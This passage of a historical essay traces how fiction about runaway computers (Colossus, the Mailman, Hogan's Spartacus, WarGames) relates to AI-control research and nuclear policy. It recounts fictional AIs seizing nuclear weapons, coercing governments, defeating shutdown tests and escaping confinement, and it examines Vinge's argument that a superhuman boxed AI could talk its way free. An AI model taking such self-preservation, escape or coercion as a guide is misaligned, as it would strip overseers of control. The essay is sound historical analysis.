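The governments give in. Colossus destroys the missile heading for Texas, but the other hits a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that the Soviets said they had been trying to reconnect Guardian and had run out of time. Colossus punishes the delay as it would have punished a refusal.

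After this, people try to regain control in several ways:

- **Forbin meets Guardian's designer in secret.** The computers find out. They order Forbin home and force the Soviet government to kill the designer by threatening to destroy Moscow.
- **Forbin pretends to have a mistress.** Colossus keeps him under constant watch but lets him be alone with a colleague, Cleo Markham, because it believes they are lovers. She carries messages between Forbin and the other scientists, which lets them make plans but does not weaken the machine.
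- **Programmers feed Colossus a test program meant to overload it.** Colossus detects the attack and has them shot.
- **Technicians secretly disarm the missiles.** During routine maintenance they replace the triggers with fakes. Colossus lets them carry on for a while, then explodes two missiles in their silos and kills thousands of people.

The last plan is the most intelligent. Forbin has realised that Colossus has power over people only through the missiles, so he does not need to reach the computer itself. The plan fails because Colossus has been watching the silos through cameras that people installed on its orders. HAL also survives as long as it does because it learns what the astronauts are planning. In both stories, people understand how to stop the machine but cannot keep their plan secret from it.

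At the end of the film, Colossus announces that it has prevented war and will now rule the world. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it, and he answers, "Never!" Jones's novel ends less firmly, with "Never?"

### Four later worries

Researchers who study loss of control worry about machines that pursue a goal too literally, that people cannot switch off, that cooperate with one another against human wishes, or that use weapons or other threats to get their way. All four dangers appear in *Colossus*, and three of them were already in print before Jones published it.

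Colossus fits Wiener's 1960 warning about literal-minded machines fairly well. Built to prevent war by deterring the Soviet Union, it prevents war instead by enslaving both sides. But it also promises to raise humanity to new heights, which nobody asked it to do. A perfectly literal machine would have stopped at preventing war, so Colossus seems to have developed goals of its own.

Fredric Brown had written about an unreachable switch in 1954. The story also resembles the modern shutdown problem less closely than it seems to. That problem is about machines that resist being shut off, and Colossus doesn't need to resist at first because its makers gave up the switch before it had done anything. The problem Jones describes could arise with a machine that had no wish to survive, as it does in *Dr. Strangelove*.

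The cooperation between the rival machines Colossus and Guardian recalls the route to world government that Good imagined in 1962. The world government they set up is a dictatorship. In 2007, Pynadath listed communication between AI systems among the film's "research challenges". Guardian has a decentralised design and Colossus a centralised one, but they find a common language in mathematics.

Coercion is Jones's most original contribution to the story. Pynadath observed that Colossus hardly needs to be clever to coerce people. A machine that controlled the world's nuclear weapons could get almost as far by following the single rule of attacking anyone who refuses a demand. This is a good criticism of the film as a story about superintelligence. The decisive mistake was giving a machine control of the missiles, which would have been a mistake even if the machine were much less intelligent.

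Sci-fi Interfaces also compares the film with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and greater abilities, because these help with almost any goal. Colossus improves its own reasoning and hardware, seizes weapons, and kills some people to control the rest. The reviewer applies a recent idea to an old film and does not claim that researchers got the idea from it.

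Pynadath's essay shows that an AI researcher knew the film and connected it with problems in his field. He does not say that he got any of these ideas from it, and he wrote about it almost forty years after its release. Other researchers could have found most of them in Wiener, Brown or Good.

### How many people saw the film

The film failed commercially. It opened in a single New York cinema in May 1970, without publicity, and earned $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August. In October the studio put it on 37 screens in and around New York, where it earned a disappointing $150,000. The film had cost $2 million, but by then it had taken only $308,828 at the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. If tickets cost about $1.50 each, those cinemas had sold roughly 200,000.

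The *New York Times* critic did like the film, and it was nominated for a Hugo, one of science fiction's main awards. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the previous decade, behind *The Exorcist*. Universal released it on video in 1988. In the science fiction magazine *Strange Horizons*, Scott calls it underrated. *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026), a post on the blog Thanks for that, Jim, suggests that it may be the most prophetic film ever made, but acknowledges that it is not well known.

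If few people saw *Colossus*, its resemblance to later events is more likely to be a coincidence, or to come from a shared source, than if the film had been famous. A small audience doesn't rule out influence, since one viewer in the right job might be enough, but showing that influence would require identifying the viewer.

Control Data Corporation was happy to advertise itself in a film about a computer that enslaves the world. According to Pynadath, it supplied the production with $4.8 million worth of its own computers. The company's name was clearly visible on them. Kubrick, by contrast, had worried about whether IBM knew that HAL was a murderer.

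### Did Colossus help create the internet?

In May 2026, members of an internet history mailing list discussed whether autonomous drones could become real Terminators. Chiappa (2026) remarked that the internet had helped thinking machines to develop, because researchers used it to communicate and trained language models on its text. Goodfellow (2026) replied in *Terminator* that it was "exactly the opposite", and that thinking machines had contributed to the rise of the internet. As evidence, he described the plot of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, including the scene where the two computers ask to be linked.

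The film came out too late to have helped start the internet. It premiered in April 1970, after engineers had made the first connection on the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that led to the internet, in October 1969. Jones's novel came out early enough to have had some effect, but J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the Pentagon's computer research programme, had already proposed in a 1963 memo that its computers be linked. American Heritage credits the internet to cooperation between government, universities and industry. Goodfellow named nobody who had read the novel and then worked on the network.

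Crocker (2026), in *Terminator*, was well placed to judge the claim because he had helped design the ARPANET's first protocols at the University of California, Los Angeles, but he described Lincos instead of addressing it. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, an artificial language for sending messages to extraterrestrials, in 1960. It starts with counting and arithmetic and builds up to logic, much as Colossus and Guardian develop their language from multiplication tables. Jones might have known about Lincos, in which case the influence ran from mathematics to fiction. But this too is only a resemblance, and Crocker did not say that Jones had used Lincos.

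### What xAI's Colossus is named after

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built one of the world's largest supercomputers in Memphis and called it Colossus. TechRadar reported that the name had raised eyebrows because of the film. In *The Mississippi Colossus*, Cardoso Llach (2025) expected computing historians to think instead of the Colossus that British codebreakers used against German ciphers during the Second World War.

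*Colossus, Skynet, and the Names We Give Our Machines* (2026), a blog post, supports both explanations. It first states as fact that the name refers to the film and criticises xAI for choosing it, but later says that xAI's engineers "almost certainly meant" the wartime computer. It gives no evidence from xAI for either claim. Until the company or Musk explains the name, nobody outside can say which machine it honours. It may honour neither, since "colossus" is also an ordinary word for something enormous.

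The University of Southern California essay also presumes that Jones's fictional computer is a tribute to the British one. But *Colossus, Skynet, and the Names We Give Our Machines* notes that the British government kept the wartime Colossus secret until the 1970s, and Jones published his novel in 1966. He might have heard of the machine during his naval service, but most of his readers could not have. Unless he had, he and the British independently chose the same name for a very large computer.

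### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and machines through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have made some rules about AI in this system, and films like *Colossus* and *Dr. Strangelove* may have influenced them.

The Soviet Union went furthest towards building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, the decision to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic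 version, with no officers, but did not build it.

Perimeter resembles the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and the Soviets even repeated the fictional mistake of keeping their deterrent secret. But its designers had a practical reason for building it, which explains the system without any influence from the film. Leaders who knew that their forces could strike back even if the leadership was killed would be under less pressure to launch at the first warning, which might be false. The blogger who wrote about xAI also cites Perimeter as evidence that military planners were seriously debating automated launch when Jones wrote his novel in 1966, but it is weak evidence because the system dates from the 1980s.

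The US Defense Department's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the government to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The following spring, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system not under "meaningful human control".

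The sponsors explained their reasons without relying on fiction. In a press release that Framingham Source reprinted, they said they wanted to protect the launch process from any future change of policy. Rep. Lieu's office (2024) said that Ted Lieu, who sponsored the bill in the House of Representatives, believed such a serious decision needed human input and accountability. The bill did not get past committee. ProPublica's *S.1394* (2023) lists no action after the day Markey introduced it. According to Fox News, Markey also tried to add the ban to the annual defence bill and argued that Congress should "keep AI away from the nuclear button".

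False alarms provide a stronger argument for human control than any film. In the best-known case, in September 1983, a satellite warning system reported American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a mistake. The makers of Colossus wanted a computer in charge because it would not panic as an officer might. But an automatic system that trusted the satellites that night would have started a war, even without any desire to rule the world. Andersen likewise writes in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that the danger of automating nuclear command takes less imagination to see than the more fanciful stories about AI and doomsday.

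Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, took the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. That consensus covers the final decision but leaves many other questions open. In Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. The Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lets a senior official waive the requirement.

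General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command responsible for US nuclear forces, referred to the film *WarGames* (1983) when he told reporters in August 2024 that visitors to his headquarters would not find a WOPR, the film's launch computer. The Washington Times (2024) reported the remark, and *STRATCOM Boss*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he made the same comparison at a Washington think tank. He wanted AI to help process large amounts of data, but he wanted people to decide what to do with the weapons.

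Cotton's remarks are evidence that *WarGames* affects how officials talk about nuclear weapons. He denied having a WOPR because he expected his listeners to be thinking of one. The remarks are not evidence that the film produced the policy, which the Defense Department had adopted two years earlier. *Colossus* is less familiar to the public, so a general who wanted to use it for the same reassurance would have had to explain the plot.

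The films may even make reassurance too easy, because officials can simply promise that no computer will launch the missiles by itself. American officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* make that promise, and also want AI to speed up decisions and help process intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* describes Pentagon plans that are not much like WOPR or Skynet but could still reduce the part people play. Machines would assess the enemy's actions and narrow down the possible responses, and a human would choose from what was left, which is almost the same situation Ascher had worried about in 1962.

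## Novels by writers close to AI research

In the second half of the 1970s, novelists began to imagine programs that, unlike Colossus in its single mountain, spread through computer networks, where switching off any one machine achieves very little. Some of these novelists worked with computers, and computer scientists read their stories. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote one of the best-known stories. In a 1993 essay, he predicted that machines would soon escape human control altogether.

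### The worms at Xerox

In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), the American government keeps its records on a national computer network, and a fugitive attacks it with programs that Brunner calls tapeworms. A tapeworm copies itself from computer to computer and replaces any deleted piece. Its author admits that he no longer knows exactly what it contains, because it adds to itself as it travels. Officials cannot kill it without destroying the network. The tapeworm is not intelligent and does roughly what its author wants, so it is out of control mainly from the government's point of view.

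*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described real programs of a similar kind. Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, which had more than 100 small computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. Each worm consisted of several copies, or segments, running on different computers. A segment checked other computers in turn until it found a free one, then got it to restart and sent it a copy of the program. The segments exchanged regular status messages, and if one stopped sending them, the others treated it as lost and searched for a replacement.

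Unlike Brunner's tapeworm, the worms could not take a computer away from its user, because outsiders could not force the computer to restart. The worms also did useful work. One woke people by telephone, another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and a third tested network connections on as many as 120 machines.

Shoch and Hupp quoted Brunner at the head of their article and again at the start of their section on control. His influence is therefore documented, but it was limited. According to their acknowledgements, they had already begun experimenting with programs that moved between machines when a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out that Brunner's novel was relevant. They had also once described such a program in terms of another science fiction work, the film *The Blob*, because the program would grow through the building at night and shrink back in the morning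 when people wanted their computers.

The technique was also older than Brunner's novel. Shoch and Hupp's *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980) lists several forerunners on the ARPANET, mostly from the early 1970s. A program called Creeper moved from one computer to another, a later version sometimes copied itself as well, and another program, Reaper, tracked down the copies. Brunner therefore seems to have supplied the name "worm" and a vivid way of describing what could go wrong.

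One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that no new segment could start properly and the surviving ones kept trying to add more. They could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of the machines that might be were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp compared the situation to a scene from Brunner, with people running around the building after a worm that kept moving.

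But they had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network to halt every segment, whatever it was doing. It worked, though it left 100 dead machines around the building. They said they had included the stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an accident, but not where the concern came from. Brunner's characters have no such message to send, and anyone about to let a program copy itself around an office could have thought of the precaution without him.

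The researchers later found that a worm could grow too large without any corruption. If someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, the segments at each end would register the others as lost and start replacements. Once the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms, both of which had followed their instructions correctly but on false information. The researchers added a separate program that watched the network and could shut down a worm that grew past set limits. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

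Shoch and Hupp also recommended Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) to readers interested in both science fiction and programs that ran on many machines. In the novel, a student writes a program to break into other people's computers. He gives it something like hunger for more computing power and something like fear of discovery. It spreads over telephone lines, becomes intelligent, and contacts him again years later. The program wants to survive because its programmer gave it that wish for another purpose. The recommendation shows that by 1982 the novel had reached people who were building self-copying programs, but not that they used anything from it.

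### An experiment on a space station

James P. Hogan sold computers to scientists for the Digital Equipment Corporation before he became a novelist. He told Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that *2001* had started him writing. He loved its technical detail but hated the mystical ending, and he complained about it so much that his colleagues told him to write something better, then bet him that he would never get it published. This is good evidence that a film about a runaway computer led Hogan to write science fiction, though he does not mention HAL in the anecdote.

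In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer network called Titan runs much of the world. Engineers on the Moon ask it to clear some ground, and it chooses a fast method that nearly kills them. Titan means no harm but lacks the common sense to see that people would object. According to Genre Go Round Reviews' *Cyber Rogues* (2015), the scientist Raymond Dyer then leads a team that wants to give Titan a sense of right and wrong and an awareness of human frailty. A network that understood people better would also be more capable, and perhaps harder to stop.

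Before upgrading Titan, Dyer's team installs a learning system called Spartacus on a space station, which PaperBackSwap's *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow* describes as a world in miniature. They give Spartacus a drive to survive and attack it in increasingly severe tests to see whether they can still switch it off. If it gets out of hand, they plan to shut it down and destroy the station. Baen's *Cyber Rogues*, the publisher's summary of the novel, adds that Spartacus might carry the fight to Earth.

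The experiment is sensible in some ways. The engineers ask their question before the world depends on the answer, whereas the astronauts in *2001* ask it on their way to Jupiter. The engineers also deliberately test a bad case. SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) explains the novel's reasoning that intelligence will probably bring self-awareness, self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and the machine may then want to remove the people who threaten it. Each step is open to question. Many animals have a survival instinct without much self-awareness, and a machine could presumably be self-aware without having the instinct. The engineers avoid having to settle this by installing the instinct themselves, but they can then learn only what a machine with that instinct would do, not whether Titan would ever develop one.

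The experiment fails because Spartacus learns from each attack. It starts defending its power supply and goes on to make weapons, until the engineers can no longer shut it down, which is what they came to test. Their method would have worked on a machine that stayed the same between tests, but if a machine learns, shutting it down once is little evidence that the engineers could do it again later.

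The war ends when Spartacus recognises that the people it is fighting are also intelligent and stops attacking them. The people on the station survive because the machine changes its mind, not because they regain control of it. Dyer gets the computer he wanted, one that understands people, but only after the safeguard has failed. Hogan's ending is hopeful about machines but gives little reason to rely on being able to switch them off. Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas* still recommends the novel's approach as worth discussing now that the problem is real.

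Hogan knew Marvin Minsky, who had advised Kubrick. Truesdale reports that Minsky paced his living room over a virtual reality idea for a later Hogan novel, *Realtime Interrupt*, exclaiming that it might just work. The story shows that the two men were talking by the early 1990s, but not that Minsky helped with the experiment on the space station.

Minsky certainly contributed to another novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), which he wrote with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison. It is about a programmer who builds the first AI with a human-like mind. In a note to unpublished chapters of the novel, Minsky recalled that Harrison had liked his theoretical book *The Society of Mind* and suggested that its ideas would reach more people as a story. Harrison drafted the action and Minsky supplied the technical material, so in this case the ideas plainly went from research into fiction.

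### The Mailman

The runaway machine in Vinge's *True Names* (1981) is a character called the Mailman, whom everyone takes for a person. Hackers meet in a shared simulated world under false names, and the government forces one of them, Roger Pollack, to help identify the Mailman. The Mailman communicates only by teleprinter and takes hours to reply. Some suspect that he is so far from Earth that his messages take that long to arrive.

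At the end, Pollack's ally Erythrina, who turns out to be an old woman with failing health, explains the delay. The Mailman was a program that needed hours of computing to produce a few seconds of conscious thought. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small program meant to grow inside a large network whatever its operators did, even by mistake. Their managers cancelled the project, either because they thought of Frankenstein or because they feared for their own power, but somebody left a copy running.

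Erythrina says the program was only doing its job by taking over the network and "protecting it from everyone—even its owners". She suspects it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail. Vinge's explanation is close to Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines. The designers wanted a guard nobody could interfere with, and they did not make an exception for themselves. Unlike in most earlier stories, the managers decide in time to stop the machine. They fail because a program is easy to copy, and cancelling a project does not delete every copy.

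Erythrina has meanwhile adapted the Mailman's program to hold her own personality, and she is gradually moving into the network. She tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, and he decides not to. He thinks humanity's future may depend for a few years on the goodwill of one or two people, and he is glad she is one of them. Pollack consents to this loss of control, and the happy outcome depends entirely on whether he has judged her correctly.

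*True Names* had a documented influence on people in computing, but little of it concerned runaway machines. Kelly (2010) reports in *Singular Visionary* that many internet veterans call it a seminal influence on their thinking about policy on privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. In *True Risks?*, the historian Janet Abbate writes that it inspired a generation of computer scientists to think in new ways about life online. She quotes Mark Pesce, a virtual reality pioneer, who credited Vinge with giving programmers a project plan. The New York Times noted in 2001 that the story's reputation had grown even though it had been out of print for years.

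### Minsky's afterword

Minsky's afterword to a 1984 edition of *True Names* discusses the danger in the story, but is mostly about how people use things they do not understand, including their own minds. The characters control vast computer systems through simple symbols such as doors and frogs. Minsky thought consciousness worked in much the same way, by controlling mental machinery without access to its workings.

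He went on to predict that people would stop writing programs in detail and would instead express their intentions, leaving intelligent programs to work out how to carry them out. In *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, his own draft of the afterword, Minsky (1984) warned of several risks. One is that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more ways it has to misunderstand what they want. Another is that people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't express it. Minsky did not believe that anyone has a single, clear set of wishes. If he was right, a machine that listened more carefully would not solve the problem, because people might not have definite wishes to express.

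The last danger he described was the "ultimate risk" that people would be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful, partly because this would spare people the effort of working out their own desires. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

This argument combines Good's self-improving machine with Wiener's machine that follows instructions literally. Minsky illustrated the risk of misunderstanding with Faust, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", the last two of which Wiener had used in 1960. Minsky listed the robots of "With Folded Hands", Colossus, HAL and the Mailman as examples of the ultimate risk. So a leading AI researcher did cite Colossus while discussing the control of real machines, though the printed afterword gets Jones's initials wrong.

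Minsky's argument does not depend on the stories, and he remembered some of them loosely. He wrote that the Mailman simply had motives of its own, but in Vinge's story Erythrina says the program was doing what its designers had built it to do, which is the most useful point in the plot. A reader who took the warning from Minsky would look out for a machine that had acquired strange new desires, whereas Vinge's plot is a reason to check the machine's original instructions.

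### The coming singularity

In March 1993 Vinge spoke at a symposium sponsored by NASA and a research institute in Ohio. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (He died in 2024, with six years of that window still to run.)

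He described four ways in which it might come about:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. Like Good, he expected superhuman minds to create still better ones, faster and faster. He called the result a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there, and people before it could no more predict what came after than animals could predict human history.

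Vinge described what would happen if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single brain cells do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge expected that hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and that even very powerful computers would never wake up.

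Vernor Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He mentioned the ban on thinking machines in *Dune*, but argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

### Vinge's doubts about confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler had accepted that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both proposals.

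Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against physical confinement. A person is locked at home, with only a narrow channel of information to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could give the masters "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. At that rate, ten years of thought inside the house take a little over five minutes outside. Wiener had worried that people would be too slow to notice a machine going wrong, but in Vinge's scenario the machine can also use the delay to plan against them.

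Besides speed, the argument assumes that the masters act on the machine's advice and that the machine wants to get out. The first assumption seems likely, since there is little point in keeping such a machine if nobody listens to it. Vinge does not argue for the second. He asks readers to imagine themselves in the house, and they bring a human prisoner's desire for freedom with them. His own Mailman shows that a machine could have a reason to escape without that desire. A machine told to protect a network has a reason to escape anyone who might interfere with its work, but the essay does not use this explanation.

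Vinge also considered speed the weaker kind of superiority. He compared it to running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. A mind better than ours, not just faster, would be much harder to imagine and presumably harder to confine.

Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Asimov's laws, on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Competition would do much less harm if a safe machine were nearly as capable as a dangerous one, or if customers were willing to pay more for safety. Vinge asserted that the rules would greatly reduce capability but did not estimate by how much.

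Vinge had hoped that a safer route would be intelligence amplification, his term for making people cleverer with better tools, networks and connections to computers. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplification could create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced human one. At the end of *True Names*, Pollack is thankful that the new power in the network began as a human being. Twelve years later, Vinge did not think a human origin was much of a guarantee.

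### Good, and the writers who felt it first

Vinge acknowledged his debt to Good. He quoted the paragraph on the intelligence explosion from Good's 1965 paper, including the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, but Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race in a 1959 paper that Vinge does not cite.

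Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, so he asked his readers for help. He liked the rule because, if people could follow it, they would have some reason to think that greater minds might be kind to them.

Vinge's essay is unusual in this history because he was a novelist commenting on the part that novelists had played. He suggested that "perhaps it was the science-fiction writers who felt the first concrete impact" of the coming change. Writers who tried to work out future technology in detail had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once have set superhuman minds millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now placed them so near that even a story about travel between the planets ought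 to include them. This was an obstacle because no human author can write a convincing character who is far more intelligent than any human.

Vinge's essay credits the mathematician John von Neumann with using the word "singularity" for accelerating technology in the 1950s, and Good with seeing some of the implications of superhuman intelligence in the 1960s, so it does not claim that science fiction had the idea first. It claims that the prospect of superhuman intelligence interfered with science fiction writers' work before it interfered with anyone else's. The evidence for this is mostly Vinge's own experience. When he says that awareness of the danger spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cites four works, of which three are fiction and two are his own. Nine of the thirty entries in his list of sources are stories or novels. One of them, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, is by the physicist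 Hannes Alfvén under a pen name, so even on this list scientists and storytellers are not clearly separate groups.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its name is documented as coming from Vinge, who had given "singularity" this meaning. But the name shows only that the founders had adopted his word, which they could have found in his essay, in his fiction, or in futurists' online discussions of both. The 2001 New York Times article, for instance, was soon posted to the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky and other enthusiasts for future technology exchanged ideas.

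Stories about murderous computers also don't easily explain Yudkowsky's early opinions. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible, and only later did he come to see control as the central problem. Good had changed his mind in the same direction. If films like *2001* or *Colossus* had formed their views, the fear would probably have come first. Vinge seems to have influenced the institute more than any particular runaway computer did, and it mainly took a forecast from him.

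### The argument from origins

Some people who dismiss AI loss of control as science fiction mean only that it sounds far-fetched. Others argue that the idea came from novelists, who choose machines that make for exciting plots, so researchers who worry about such machines are worrying about a fiction.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Brunner's tapeworm is an example. In 1982 Shoch and Hupp thought that an all-powerful program loose in a network was well beyond what anyone could build. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program on the internet that spread much more aggressively than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Anyone who had dismissed the danger because it came from a novel would have been wrong. But the 1988 worm does not make the Mailman any more likely. Brunner's novel was not evidence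 for or against real worms, because whether they were possible depended on how networks worked.

An idea's origin matters when it is the only reason to believe the idea. Someone who expects computers to rebel only because HAL did has no good reason to, since Clarke and Kubrick made HAL up. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating stories as evidence. It therefore helps to remove the fiction from an argument and see what remains. Minsky's warning about careless design loses only its illustrations. Vinge's essay keeps its hardware trend and its point about competition, both of which people can check against events. The case against confinement loses the most, because it relies on readers to imagine why the AI would want to escape, much as a novel would.

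Critics could also make a more modest argument from the ideas' origins in fiction. Researchers who grew up on these stories may find it easier to picture a machine fighting its makers than people gradually handing decisions to software, and so may pay too much attention to the first danger. That would be a reason to distrust their judgment about which dangers are most likely, even if each danger is real. To show that this has happened, critics would need to compare researchers who read such novels with researchers who did not. The argument also overstates how much came from fiction, since Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and not from a novelist.

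## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two presidents

*WarGames*, the film General Cotton mentioned to reporters in 2024, has had a better-documented effect on government than any other story about a runaway computer. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later he asked the country's most senior military officer whether something like it could happen, and in September 1984 he signed a directive on computer security. But the directive dealt with people breaking into computers and had almost nothing to do with runaway computers.

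### Two plots in one film

*WarGames* opens with a drill in which an officer in a missile silo, believing the launch order is real, refuses to turn his key. More than a fifth of the crews fail to launch, so officials replace them with a computer called the WOPR, which continually simulates nuclear wars.

David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, finds the machine while looking for unreleased computer games. His home computer dials one telephone number after another to find other computers, and he gets into the WOPR with a password its designer left behind. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The WOPR then shows a fake Soviet attack to the officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. It keeps playing after Lightman disconnects, and nearly launches real missiles before it learns from playing noughts and crosses against itself that some games have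 no winner.

In *WarGames*, the intruder and the machine's control of the missiles are separate problems. Better security would have kept Lightman out, but the WOPR would still have controlled the missiles, and a careless technician could have started the same game. If the officers had kept their launch keys, Lightman could still have caused a frightening false alarm, but the machine could not have launched anything.

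Experts contributed to both plots. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls meeting Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Ware told him that an outsider could get into NORAD's supposedly isolated computers because some staff left an opening so they could work from home at weekends.

Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, toured NORAD's headquarters, and its commander, General James Hartinger, invited them for a drink. According to Lasker, Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons and complained that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out of the process to make it faster. He said there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge. Lasker told these stories decades later and may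 have embellished them, but in them he credits serving officials and researchers with ideas that audiences thought came from Hollywood.

### From Camp David to a directive

Reagan saw the film the day after it opened. Lasker knew the Reagans, who had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties, and arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. The date is reliable because The War Zone links it to the Reagan Library's list of films the couple watched.

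Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary, watched WarGames with the Reagans. He told MEL Magazine that everybody was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to Lightman's trick of using the ring from a drinks can to make a free call from a payphone.

Most writers rely on the journalist Fred Kaplan for what happened next. Kaplan (2016) drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. By his account, Reagan put down his notes at a White House meeting on 8 June and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length. Then he asked General John Vessey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was "much worse than you think".

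It isn't clear what Reagan meant by "something like this". Kaplan follows the quotation with his own gloss, asking whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) puts that gloss inside the quotation marks, so that Reagan appears to have asked specifically about a break-in. But Weinberg understood Nancy Reagan's question at Camp David to be about a computer malfunction that almost causes a nuclear disaster. In a Washington Times opinion piece (2018), a writer who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan thought this was the only one that had affected his thinking in office, and summarised it as the story of a military computer that goes haywire. Reagan may well have been asking about a malfunction rather than a break-in.

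The answer he got was about intruders. Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so he would naturally think first of people breaking in. Latham replied quickly, so he probably knew the answer already.

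Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, working groups and studies, which ended when he signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. The White House's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), observed that telephone networks and computers were merging and that the combined systems were easy to intercept or enter. It named foreign intelligence services as the main threat, and also listed terrorists and criminals.

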